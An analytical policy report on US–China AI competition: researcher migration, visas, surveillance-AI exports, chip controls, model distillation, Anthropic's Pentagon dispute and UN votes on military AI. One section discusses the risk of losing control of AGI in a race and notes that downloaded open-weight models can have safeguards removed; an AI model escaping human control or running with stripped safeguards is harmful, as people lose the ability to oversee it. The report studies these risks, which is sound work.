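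Some of the ten who left are influential. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. Many American start-ups now use the company's open-weight Kimi models. More recently, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, which also describes Chinese companies recruiting at NeurIPS.

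DeepSeek is the usual example of a laboratory that didn't need people from abroad. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a degree from outside China. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further and describes the whole team as educated in China. That is probably too strong. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution examined the researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers and found that about a quarter had studied or worked in the United States.

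American laboratories depend more on people from China than Chinese laboratories do on people from America. About 35% of the 2025 authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, as many as had one from the United States. Of 483 people OpenAI credited for GPT-5, including designers and marketing staff, 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution.

### Visas and recruitment

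Visa policy could affect both researchers and engineers. From 2018 the United States made it harder for many Chinese students to get or renew visas, and in May 2020 it barred graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it linked to the Chinese military. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but three months later President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B visa applications for workers outside the country. The H-1B is the main US visa for skilled workers.

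China has moved in the other direction. Its Qiming Plan offers returning researchers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing, according to The Economist. In October 2025 China also introduced the K visa, which lets young science and technology graduates from abroad apply without an invitation from an employer.

The number of Chinese students in the United States fell by 4% in the 2024–25 academic year, to about 266,000, and in autumn 2025 American universities reported 17% fewer new international students. These figures cover all subjects and can't be used to separate the effect of visas from other causes, such as cuts in research funding, better jobs in China or fear of suspicion. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of Chinese-identifying university researchers felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Purdue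 University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked about its researchers' links with China.

The NeurIPS figures don't isolate the effect of visas either. Chinese universities and companies improved greatly after 2019, which could also explain some of the rise from 37% to 68%. A better test would compare Chinese applicants who narrowly obtained an American visa with similar applicants who didn't, and follow both groups for several years.

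The economist Britta Glennon studied how multinational companies responded to limits on H-1B visas. She found that when their applications were rejected, they employed more people abroad, especially in Canada, China and India. On average they added about four foreign jobs for every ten visas they couldn't get. A visa restriction can therefore change which country an engineer works in without changing the employer.

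Short visits also matter for committee engineers. A delegate whose visa arrives late misses the conversations between sessions, where members often settle disagreements. The United States Studies Centre recommends that standards bodies let people join meetings online where possible. Online access would help with drafting and comments but would be a poor substitute for the personal contact that Dokko and Rosenkopf designed their measure to capture.

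### How researchers could affect standards

Neither Sheehan and Zhuang nor The Economist checked whether the researchers they counted took part in standards work. To test whether researchers' moves affect standards, someone would have to match lists of conference authors with lists of experts in SC 42 and similar groups, then compare what those groups adopted before and after people moved. This could be done at the IETF, where the records are public, but would be much harder at ISO. For now, one can only describe how such moves might affect standards.

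One way researchers can carry influence over standards to another country is through the models they build there. Yang's move helped China produce models that programmers in other countries use. If Moonshot also published a new format for agents to call tools, and other companies copied it, that format could become a de facto standard. Otherwise, the models could gain users without changing standards.

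Researchers also design tests. Before joining Tencent, Yao helped to create SWE-bench, a set of real software faults that many American and Chinese developers have used to measure how well their models write code. Yao's move gave China a skilled test designer, but SWE-bench remained public, so the United States kept access to it and experts from either country could propose its method to SC 42. A test's influence may depend more on how many laboratories use it than on where its authors live.

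Government institutes connect researchers to standards more directly. Geoffrey Irving joined what is now Britain's AI Security Institute after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. People who have trained large models know which tests a developer could easily pass without making its product safer. These institutes run the joint tests described earlier, and NIST, which houses the American institute, also writes drafts for standards bodies. A few good appointments could therefore affect an AI testing standard more than a change of several percentage points in the NeurIPS figures.

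Governments can't recruit every AI researcher who works in their country, however. American federal agencies can generally hire only citizens, which excludes many of the foreign researchers at American companies and universities. Leading laboratories can also offer several times a civil servant's salary. The United States could therefore keep most of its AI researchers and still have too few in the institute that develops its tests.

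Some of today's researchers will eventually join standards committees. At 3GPP, the average chair had first attended more than twelve years before becoming chair. If today's researchers follow the same pattern, a graduate who stayed in China in 2025 and soon started going to meetings might be leading a working group in the late 2030s.

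## Does a democratic lead in frontier AI limit authoritarian misuse?

Some AI companies and governments want democracies to lead in AI for reasons other than setting standards. They argue that if companies based in democracies stay ahead in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), authoritarian governments will find it harder to use AI for repression and war. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has made this case in detail. A lead could plausibly delay some military and cyber uses of AI. It would limit surveillance much less, because governments can already buy or build surveillance technology without frontier models.

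### The argument and who makes it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined the strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, expanding quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described the dangers he wants to prevent, including a global dictatorship. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, compares a future in which the United States is far ahead of China with one in which the two are nearly level. The argument in these three texts has four premises:

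1. Repression has always depended on people to carry it out, and AI could take over their work.
2. The most capable models would make repression and conquest much more effective than older ones do, so it matters who has them first.
3. The United States and its allies can hold a lead of 12 to 24 months by controlling access to chips and models.
4. Whoever holds the lead can deny dangerous capabilities to authoritarian governments or influence how they use them.

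Anthropic also expects a lead to attract partner countries, which is a separate claim.

Anthropic would profit from most of the policies it recommends. It sells access to frontier models and competes with Chinese developers that give away somewhat weaker ones. Tighter chip controls would slow these competitors, penalties for copying its models' outputs would protect its product, and export promotion would help it find customers. However, Amodei said in February 2026 that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Nvidia, which has lobbied against the controls, also has a commercial interest because it sells AI chips.

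### Could AI replace the enforcers?

Amodei argues that autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, and that people are often unwilling to be as brutal as the orders require. Such reluctance has sometimes stopped a government from using force, but no population can rely on it. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German forces waiting there did not attack them. In Beijing four months earlier, one general refused to lead his troops against demonstrators, but other commanders obeyed, and the army killed hundreds of people or more.

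Software can take over some of the enforcers' work much sooner than the rest. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million. They spent much of their time opening letters, listening to telephone calls and writing reports. A language model can already do most of the reading and writing, but it can't arrest or guard anyone.

In China's campaign in Xinjiang, software produced lists of suspects, while people made the arrests and ran the camps. According to documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, a police data system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and detained another 706 as criminal suspects.

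A government could replace all its human enforcers only with machines that can use force. Amodei's example is swarms of armed drones controlled by powerful AI, though he acknowledges that drone warfare is not yet fully autonomous. Until such weapons exist in large numbers, AI mainly lets the same number of officials identify more opponents. That can make repression much worse, but a government still falls if its police and soldiers stop obeying.

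### Who sells surveillance AI, and to whom?

The best data on the spread of surveillance AI come from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (revised 2025), for which Beraja, Kao and colleagues compiled facial recognition deals. They started with the 1,300 sources in a Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance. They then searched company websites and news reports for more deals, and did the same for 2,878 companies in a financial database. Software extracted the buyer, seller and year from each source, and research assistants checked the results. The final dataset has 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136.

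| | China | United States | Other exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals, 2008–2021 | 250 | 215 | 1,171 |
| Average deals per mature democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 | 14.2 |
| Average deals per autocracy or weak democracy | 2.2 | 0.8 | 5.5 |

The averages cover the 100 largest economies, which Beraja and colleagues grouped by a standard index of political regimes. China sold more than any other country, but sellers outside China made about three-quarters of the deals with autocracies and weak democracies.

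Beraja and colleagues then compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics, to check whether China simply trades more with autocracies. Allowing for distance and the size of the buyer's economy, China was about as likely to sell the other technologies to autocracies and weak democracies as to other countries, but about 22 percentage points more likely to sell them surveillance AI. Chinese aid didn't explain this difference either. American sales showed no significant difference of this kind.

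Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more from China when they faced protests and other unrest. A one standard deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a Chinese deal in the same year. The estimates are fairly imprecise, but purchases from China did not increase in the years before the unrest, and there was no similar pattern in American sales.

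Countries that bought Chinese camera systems during unrest later held less fair elections. Beraja and colleagues think the likelier explanation is that governments tightening their control buy cameras and interfere with elections as part of the same effort, and they don't conclude that the cameras caused the change. They also report that only one of the 21 countries that bought the most during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large almost one time in five.

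Beraja, Kao and colleagues' 2023 version of the study used the same deals and already contained the findings on China and unrest. Because American companies might hide sales to autocracies, the 2025 version adds a comparison without the United States, in which the results for China hardly change. That version also adds the finding that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI from any source.

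That finding compares surveillance AI with other technologies. Autocracies and weak democracies were about as likely as mature democracies to import surveillance AI from a given country, with a difference of about half a percentage point, but they were 3.8 percentage points less likely to import other advanced technologies.

Older figures of 201 Chinese and 128 American deals also circulate. They come from the introduction to a January 2023 draft by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, but the draft's data section already gave 250 and 215.

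### Does surveillance need frontier models?

Every deal in the study predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Companies in dozens of countries can make the specialised models used for facial recognition, which are far smaller than today's frontier models. An American lead in frontier AI could not have prevented these sales, and it will not remove cameras that cities have already installed.

Frontier models might add the ability to understand what people say. Amodei fears that a government could read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with it, including those who never say so openly. But a government doesn't need the best model for much of this. Suppose the 10 million people in a city each send 50 messages a day, averaging 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). That makes 10 billion tokens a day. If a small open-weight model costs $0.10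 per million tokens to run, sorting every message would cost $1,000 a day.

If the cheap model wrongly flagged 1% of those 500 million messages, officials would face 5 million false alarms a day. A frontier model that was wrong a tenth as often would reduce that to 500,000. The difference could matter a lot to a government that wants to find a few real organisers, but it matters less to one that wants to frighten everybody, since punishing some innocent people also spreads fear.

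The premise that frontier capability matters is more convincing for contests against a capable opponent than for domestic surveillance. Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find unknown software flaws and combine them into an attack. Such flaws lose their value once the defender repairs them, so it helps to find them first. A government watching its own citizens does not face this time pressure, because most of them have no comparable AI to defend themselves with.

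### How large is the lead?

Anthropic estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but calls such estimates uncertain. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to fourteen months. These comparisons can understate the lead, because American companies hold back some of their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

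The gap in compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models, is much wider. An analysis cited by Anthropic forecasts that the chips Huawei makes will have 4% of the total processing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Another study cited by Anthropic estimates that if the United States tightened its controls, it would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector.

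An elevenfold compute advantage could in principle produce the lead Anthropic wants. Epoch AI found that the compute behind frontier models grew roughly four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. At four times a year, a country with one-eleventh of the compute would reach the same level about 21 months later (4^1.73 ≈ 11). By the same calculation, a seven-month lag implies a disadvantage of only about 2.2 to 1. Chinese developers are therefore much closer to the frontier than their domestic chip supply would suggest.

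Anthropic attributes Chinese laboratories' progress in catching up mainly to their access to American chips and their copying of American models. It accepts that these laboratories have world-class researchers, but argues that better methods haven't made up for their lack of compute and that finding such methods takes compute too. If Anthropic is right, cutting off both the chips and the copying could lengthen the lead considerably. If efficient training and published research explain more of the catching up, stricter controls would add less, and a lead of 12 to 24 months would be hard to hold.

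### How chips and capabilities leak

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has sometimes loosened those restrictions. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers. Amodei opposes such sales and compares them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If a democratic lead relies on chip controls, it depends on each administration's willingness to keep them.

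Some chips reach China illegally. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in South-East Asia. American export law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend it to remote use, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. The Bureau of Industry and Security's licence rule for countries such as Indonesia addresses part of the problem.

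In distillation, a laboratory sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

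Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped to narrow the gap. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an American official calling it the main reason, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, and developers everywhere distil their own models.

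An American company could stop most distillation by limiting a model to a few trusted customers, but it would lose sales. Anthropic wants the United States both to restrict access to American models and to win customers for them around the world. These aims partly conflict because every new market brings more accounts through which someone could copy a model.

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so they cannot control who uses them. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military use. Chinese open-weight models are now more capable than that Llama model, and any government can download them, remove their safeguards and run them without the developer's knowledge. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves. That may slow the spread of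 new capabilities to other autocracies, but those governments can still use the models they already have.

### What could the leader do with a lead?

A lead can give defenders time to fix security flaws before attackers catch up. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. If a rival needs 18 months to build a similar model, it will find fewer flaws left to exploit. This benefit lasts after the rival catches up, provided that people install the fixes.

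It is harder to see how a lead would stop a government from repressing its own people. Suppose some level of AI capability would let China monitor every private conversation, and that the United States, with an 18-month lead, reaches it in early 2028 and China in the summer of 2029. During those 18 months, the United States could offer China access to medicines and other benefits of AI in return for limits on surveillance. But the Chinese leadership regards political control as essential to its survival, and it would know that it could get the capability without conditions by waiting.

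Amodei replies that he expects AI to help design its own successors, which could turn a modest lead into one that nobody could close. Waiting would then be a poor strategy. But this makes the argument depend on the lead continuing to grow, which is a much stronger claim than a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei also accepts that a balance of power between countries would not protect the people inside them. Countries with advanced AI could be unable to defeat one another and still repress their own populations.

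A runaway advantage would also give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the threats he worries about, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of both undemocratic countries with large data centres and AI companies. Democracies normally rely on many soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and some of them would refuse an illegal one. If a few people could run a surveillance system or a drone army, that protection would weaken in the United States as well as in China.

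### What democracies sell

Companies in democracies also supply repressive governments. In Beraja and colleagues' data, American companies made about a quarter of their surveillance deals with autocracies and weak democracies, compared with 44% for Chinese companies. Sales by American companies during unrest were associated with a decline in the quality of elections, and this estimate was about as large as the estimate for Chinese companies but much less certain.

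Of the 23 American companies in the data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had policies restricting such exports. Companies can drop these policies when they choose. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

Amodei warns that an undemocratic government could seize an American-built data centre on its territory and use the AI running there. He considers this less dangerous than such a government being able to develop frontier models itself. The American agreement to export advanced chips to Qatar increases the risk of seizure. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has also invested in Anthropic.

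### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit what its own government could do with its models. It had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the Pentagon demanded that the company allow every lawful use. When talks failed in February, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The government more typically gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

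Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish the company for refusing its terms. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that her order permanently blocked the measures Anthropic had challenged, including an instruction to federal agencies to cut ties with the company and a ban on military contractors doing unrelated business with it.

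On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for President Trump. The Washington court doesn't hear appeals from California, so it did not overturn Lin's order. But its decision lets the Pentagon bar a company from military contracts after it has refused to allow uses that are legal.

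Even a successful refusal would have had a limited effect. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break in February, and said it too ruled out domestic mass surveillance. A government that wants fewer conditions can look for another supplier or run an open-weight model itself. Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered only Americans, so it did not protect people in other countries whom American agencies might monitor.

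### What the law forbids

When a customer may make "every lawful use" of a model, the law is the only limit. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, but Amodei argues that the government could probably record everything people say in public places without violating it. Before AI, nobody could have listened to all those recordings, but AI could transcribe them and estimate each speaker's loyalties. American agencies also buy personal data from commercial brokers, which can let them avoid seeking a warrant. Amodei would support new civil liberties legislation or even a constitutional amendment.

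No American law bans autonomous weapons outright. A Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can itself revise, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The EU's AI Act goes further by banning some uses, including most live facial recognition by police in public places. But it doesn't apply to military or national security uses, and it doesn't prevent a European company from selling a banned system to a government elsewhere. Separate EU export rules require licences for some surveillance technology.

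Companies face few specific limits on political misuse of their own models. Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which mainly protects shareholders, is enough for companies this powerful. He suggests that they publicly commit not to build private military hardware or use their products for propaganda. A public promise would make a breach more embarrassing, but without a law or contract behind it, a company could withdraw it, as Google did.

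### Is racing for a lead itself the danger?

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, rejects the whole strategy. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argues that the competition for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, is a "suicide race" rather than an arms race. In his view, the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but both sides lose if either one builds AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He thinks AGI will probably arrive before the control problem is solved. If the United States races, he expects China to do the same and both to neglect safety.

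Tegmark instead proposes "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific purposes such as developing medicines or driving cars. Each country would adopt binding safety standards in its own interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. A company could release AGI only after showing, with numbers, that the risk was low enough. Tegmark expects the United States and China to coordinate their standards later and then press other countries to adopt them.

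Whether restraint is in a country's own interest depends on what the other country does. Suppose whoever builds AGI first has a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would cost both countries 1,000 points. If control holds, the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 50. If both hold back, each gains 40. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. A country's average results would then be:

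| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 40 | −145 |
| **Country races** | −10 | −77.5 |

If a country expects its rival to hold back, it does better by holding back too. If it expects the rival to race, it does better by racing, because it would suffer from a loss of control either way. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable, but the race is far worse. Tegmark's proposal requires each country to have good reason to believe that the other is complying, which national standards alone don't provide.

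The size of the risk matters as much. If the chance of losing control were 2% instead of 10%, a country would get an average payoff of 78 by racing against a rival that held back, and would race whatever the rival did. Amodei is less pessimistic than Tegmark. He calls the danger real but rejects the view that theory alone makes it inevitable or even probable. He also fears a permanent dictatorship more than many of his critics do. One commenter on Tegmark's essay said the central disagreement is whether loss of control is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. Another replied that the way to win is to reach an agreement rather than simply stay out of the race, and pointed to the poor record of treaties on nuclear weapons and the climate.

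Anthropic answers the racing objection by arguing that the danger comes from a close race. If Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind, companies on both sides have a reason to skip safety tests, and governments have a reason not to regulate. A long lead would give the leader time to be careful. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories do less safety work, noting that only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

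This answer leaves out competition among American companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could all be two years ahead of China but within weeks of one another, and so have the same reason to skip tests. A lead over China would make AI safer only if the companies agreed to use the extra time for safety or the government required them to. A country also has to compete for the lead before it can benefit from it, so the risks that Tegmark describes would be highest while the countries were nearly level.

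### What a lead could and could not delay

Different kinds of misuse need different levels of capability. The table lists the effects expected if the United States holds an 18-month lead and closes most of the leaks.

| Misuse | What it requires | Likely effect of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using unknown software flaws | A model that finds flaws before defenders do | Defenders can repair many flaws first |
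| New weapons and military planning | Frontier models, factories and trained forces | Delay, possibly with some deterrence |
| Automated political propaganda | A good language model and access to an audience | Delay for the most persuasive systems only |
| Searching messages for dissent | A cheap open-weight model and access to the messages | Little |
| Facial recognition in public places | Specialised models and cameras already on sale | None |
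| Mass surveillance by a democratic government | Domestic models and weak legal limits | None, and better models could make it easier |

Even where a lead helps, its value depends on how people use the time. Hospitals and water companies often run old software for years, so a flaw that a frontier model finds in 2028 may still be unpatched when a rival's model finds it in 2029. Military advantages also take time to use, because a better drone design has no effect until a factory builds the drones.

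Export rules could restrict some of the surveillance trade that a lead in frontier models does not affect. Beraja and colleagues suggest treating surveillance AI like other goods that harm people beyond the buyer and seller, such as technologies with both civilian and military uses. A government could then require a licence for each sale and refuse it if the buyer was likely to use the system for repression. China would probably not take part, but companies outside China and the United States made about two-thirds of the sales to autocracies and weak democracies. Germany alone made 124 deals for "smart city" systems, more than any country except China. Democracies could therefore restrict much of this trade without leading in frontier AI.

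## Does a democratic lead build coalitions around norms for AI?

Anthropic also argues that a democratic lead in frontier AI would help build a coalition around AI norms. In the favourable scenario of its *2028* paper, a commanding American advantage makes the United States and its allies "more attractive partners", and more countries then buy American AI and join the coalition that sets global norms. The larger coalition strengthens the lead in turn. The United States also gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

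Little in the record since 2023 suggests that a democratic lead builds coalitions around norms for AI. American companies have led throughout, but in 2025 the US government went from sponsoring norms for AI to voting against them, and most of its allies didn't follow. Countries without a leading AI company wrote many of the texts that attracted the most support.

### What the claim predicts

If a lead attracts partners to the leader's norms, countries that aren't already American allies should join American-backed texts, in greater numbers as the lead grows. When the leader changes its position, the coalition should tend to follow. A rival that is behind should also accept limits it previously refused, without getting as much in return.

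The lead also has to give other countries a reason to accept the norm. Suppose an American frontier model is worth $50 million a year more to a country than the best alternative, and following a norm against mass surveillance would cost its government $10 million a year. If American companies may sell only to countries that accept the norm, the government gains $40 million a year by accepting. If they may sell to everyone, the government can have the model anyway and would lose $10 million a year by accepting. If the lead shrinks until the American model is worth only $8 million a year more, the government will refuse in both cases. In this example, the norm spreads only if the lead is large and the leader makes access conditional on accepting the norm.

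The American export programme sets no such condition on how buyers may use AI on their own people. Governments might still join a coalition around AI norms to please a country whose technology they need, but that is a weaker motive.

The democratic lead has so far been shorter than the one in Anthropic's scenario. A longer lead might attract more countries, but nobody has yet been able to observe one.

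### Declarations on military AI

Norms for military AI are the most contested. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. Governments that endorse it agree to review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their life, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration bans no weapon and isn't legally binding. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revision left this out.

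About 30 countries had endorsed the declaration by the start of November 2023, and 58 had done so a year later. In the military field, this growth is the best evidence for Anthropic's claim. But most of the endorsers were European countries or other American allies, such as Japan and South Korea, which had reasons to support Washington whether or not it led in AI. Malawi and Morocco also joined, but China, Russia, India and Brazil did not.

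The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called REAIM, for "Responsible AI in the Military Domain". Russia endorsed none of the resulting texts.

| Text | Supporting countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, as of November 2024 | 58 | Yes | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
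| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

The texts became more specific over time. In The Hague, governments called in general terms for responsible use. The Seoul blueprint included human control over nuclear weapons decisions. China sent a delegation to Seoul but didn't endorse the blueprint. In A Coruña, Spain, governments considered 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada and South Korea but not the United States.

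Support fell by more than 40% between the Seoul and A Coruña summits, while American companies kept their lead. The US government's decision to stay out may have led other governments to do the same. That would mean American participation attracts countries, but the United States could have participated whether or not it had the best models. Some governments may also have disliked the more detailed text, or hesitated to limit weapons they might soon need.

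### Votes at the United Nations

UN votes are a better test than declarations, because nearly every country takes part and each country's vote is public. Austria has led a series of resolutions on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored resolutions on military AI in general. Mexico and other countries proposed the one on AI in nuclear command systems, according to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

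The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each text before the full Assembly does. The table gives only committee votes. Most of the figures come from the United Nations, Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025), and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

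| Subject and year | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| Military AI, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | For |
| Military AI, 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 | Against |

The United States changed sides in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. Klare reports that its delegation objected that a resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution only encouraged governments to study the opportunities and risks and arranged a three-day meeting for them to exchange views.

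When the full General Assembly voted on military AI in December 2025, only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in voting against the text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The same five countries and Belarus opposed the text on autonomous weapons. The United States was the only NATO member to oppose either text, though two others, Poland and Türkiye, abstained on autonomous weapons. China also abstained on autonomous weapons, and it neither opposed the military AI text nor abstained on it.

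The fall from 161 to 156 votes on autonomous weapons probably means little. A few weeks later, 164 countries voted for the 2025 resolution in the full Assembly, so absences alone can shift the total by more than five. In 2026, 163 countries voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The majority therefore stayed about the same size when the country with the most capable AI left it.

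The United States was less isolated on nuclear weapons. France and Britain joined it and Russia in opposing an Assembly resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that include AI, while Japan abstained. The American, British and French governments had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so their votes against the resolution don't show that they reject the norm. The division also looks much like older ones over nuclear weapons, with countries that have them, or rely on an ally's, more reluctant to support the text.

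Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons have shown how little a large majority can achieve under a consensus rule. They are held under a treaty on conventional weapons with 128 parties, any one of which can block a decision. In September 2026 governments agreed on a text, although the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

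Before the November meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had supported such negotiations. After a week of talks, governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The American lead in AI may have made a coalition harder to build here, since a country that expects to have the best weapons has more to lose from restricting them.

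### A treaty, a code and four summits

The United States has been more willing to join texts on civilian AI, but has seldom started them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Countries that join must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people a way to challenge harmful decisions. National security activities are exempt.

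The United States isn't a member of the Council of Europe but took part in negotiating its AI treaty. American negotiators wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies. Under the compromise, each country must also address risks from private companies, but can either apply the treaty's obligations to them directly or take other measures. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign in September 2024, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in early 2025. The United States isn't bound by the treaty because it hasn't ratified it.

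American influence helped make this treaty acceptable to countries outside Europe, but partly by weakening it. The leading country's participation can therefore widen a coalition while reducing what its members have to do. Counting signatures would measure only the increase in membership.

The G7's Hiroshima process is closer to what Anthropic has in mind, since wealthy democracies agreed on a code for developers of advanced AI and then invited others to support it. Japan started the process in 2023, when it chaired the G7, and in May 2024 launched a "Friends Group" of 49 countries and regions, which don't have to turn the code into law. In February 2025 the OECD began collecting companies' reports on how they follow the code, and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all filed reports in the first round. American participation mattered greatly because most of the leading developers the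 code addresses are American, but Japan did most of the diplomatic work.

The series of global AI summits began in Britain in 2023 and has involved both the United States and China.

| Summit | Supporters of the main statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
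| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed |

The New Delhi figure comes from Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026), which says more than 80 countries signed at first, others joined later, and the eventual supporters included Britain, France and Russia.

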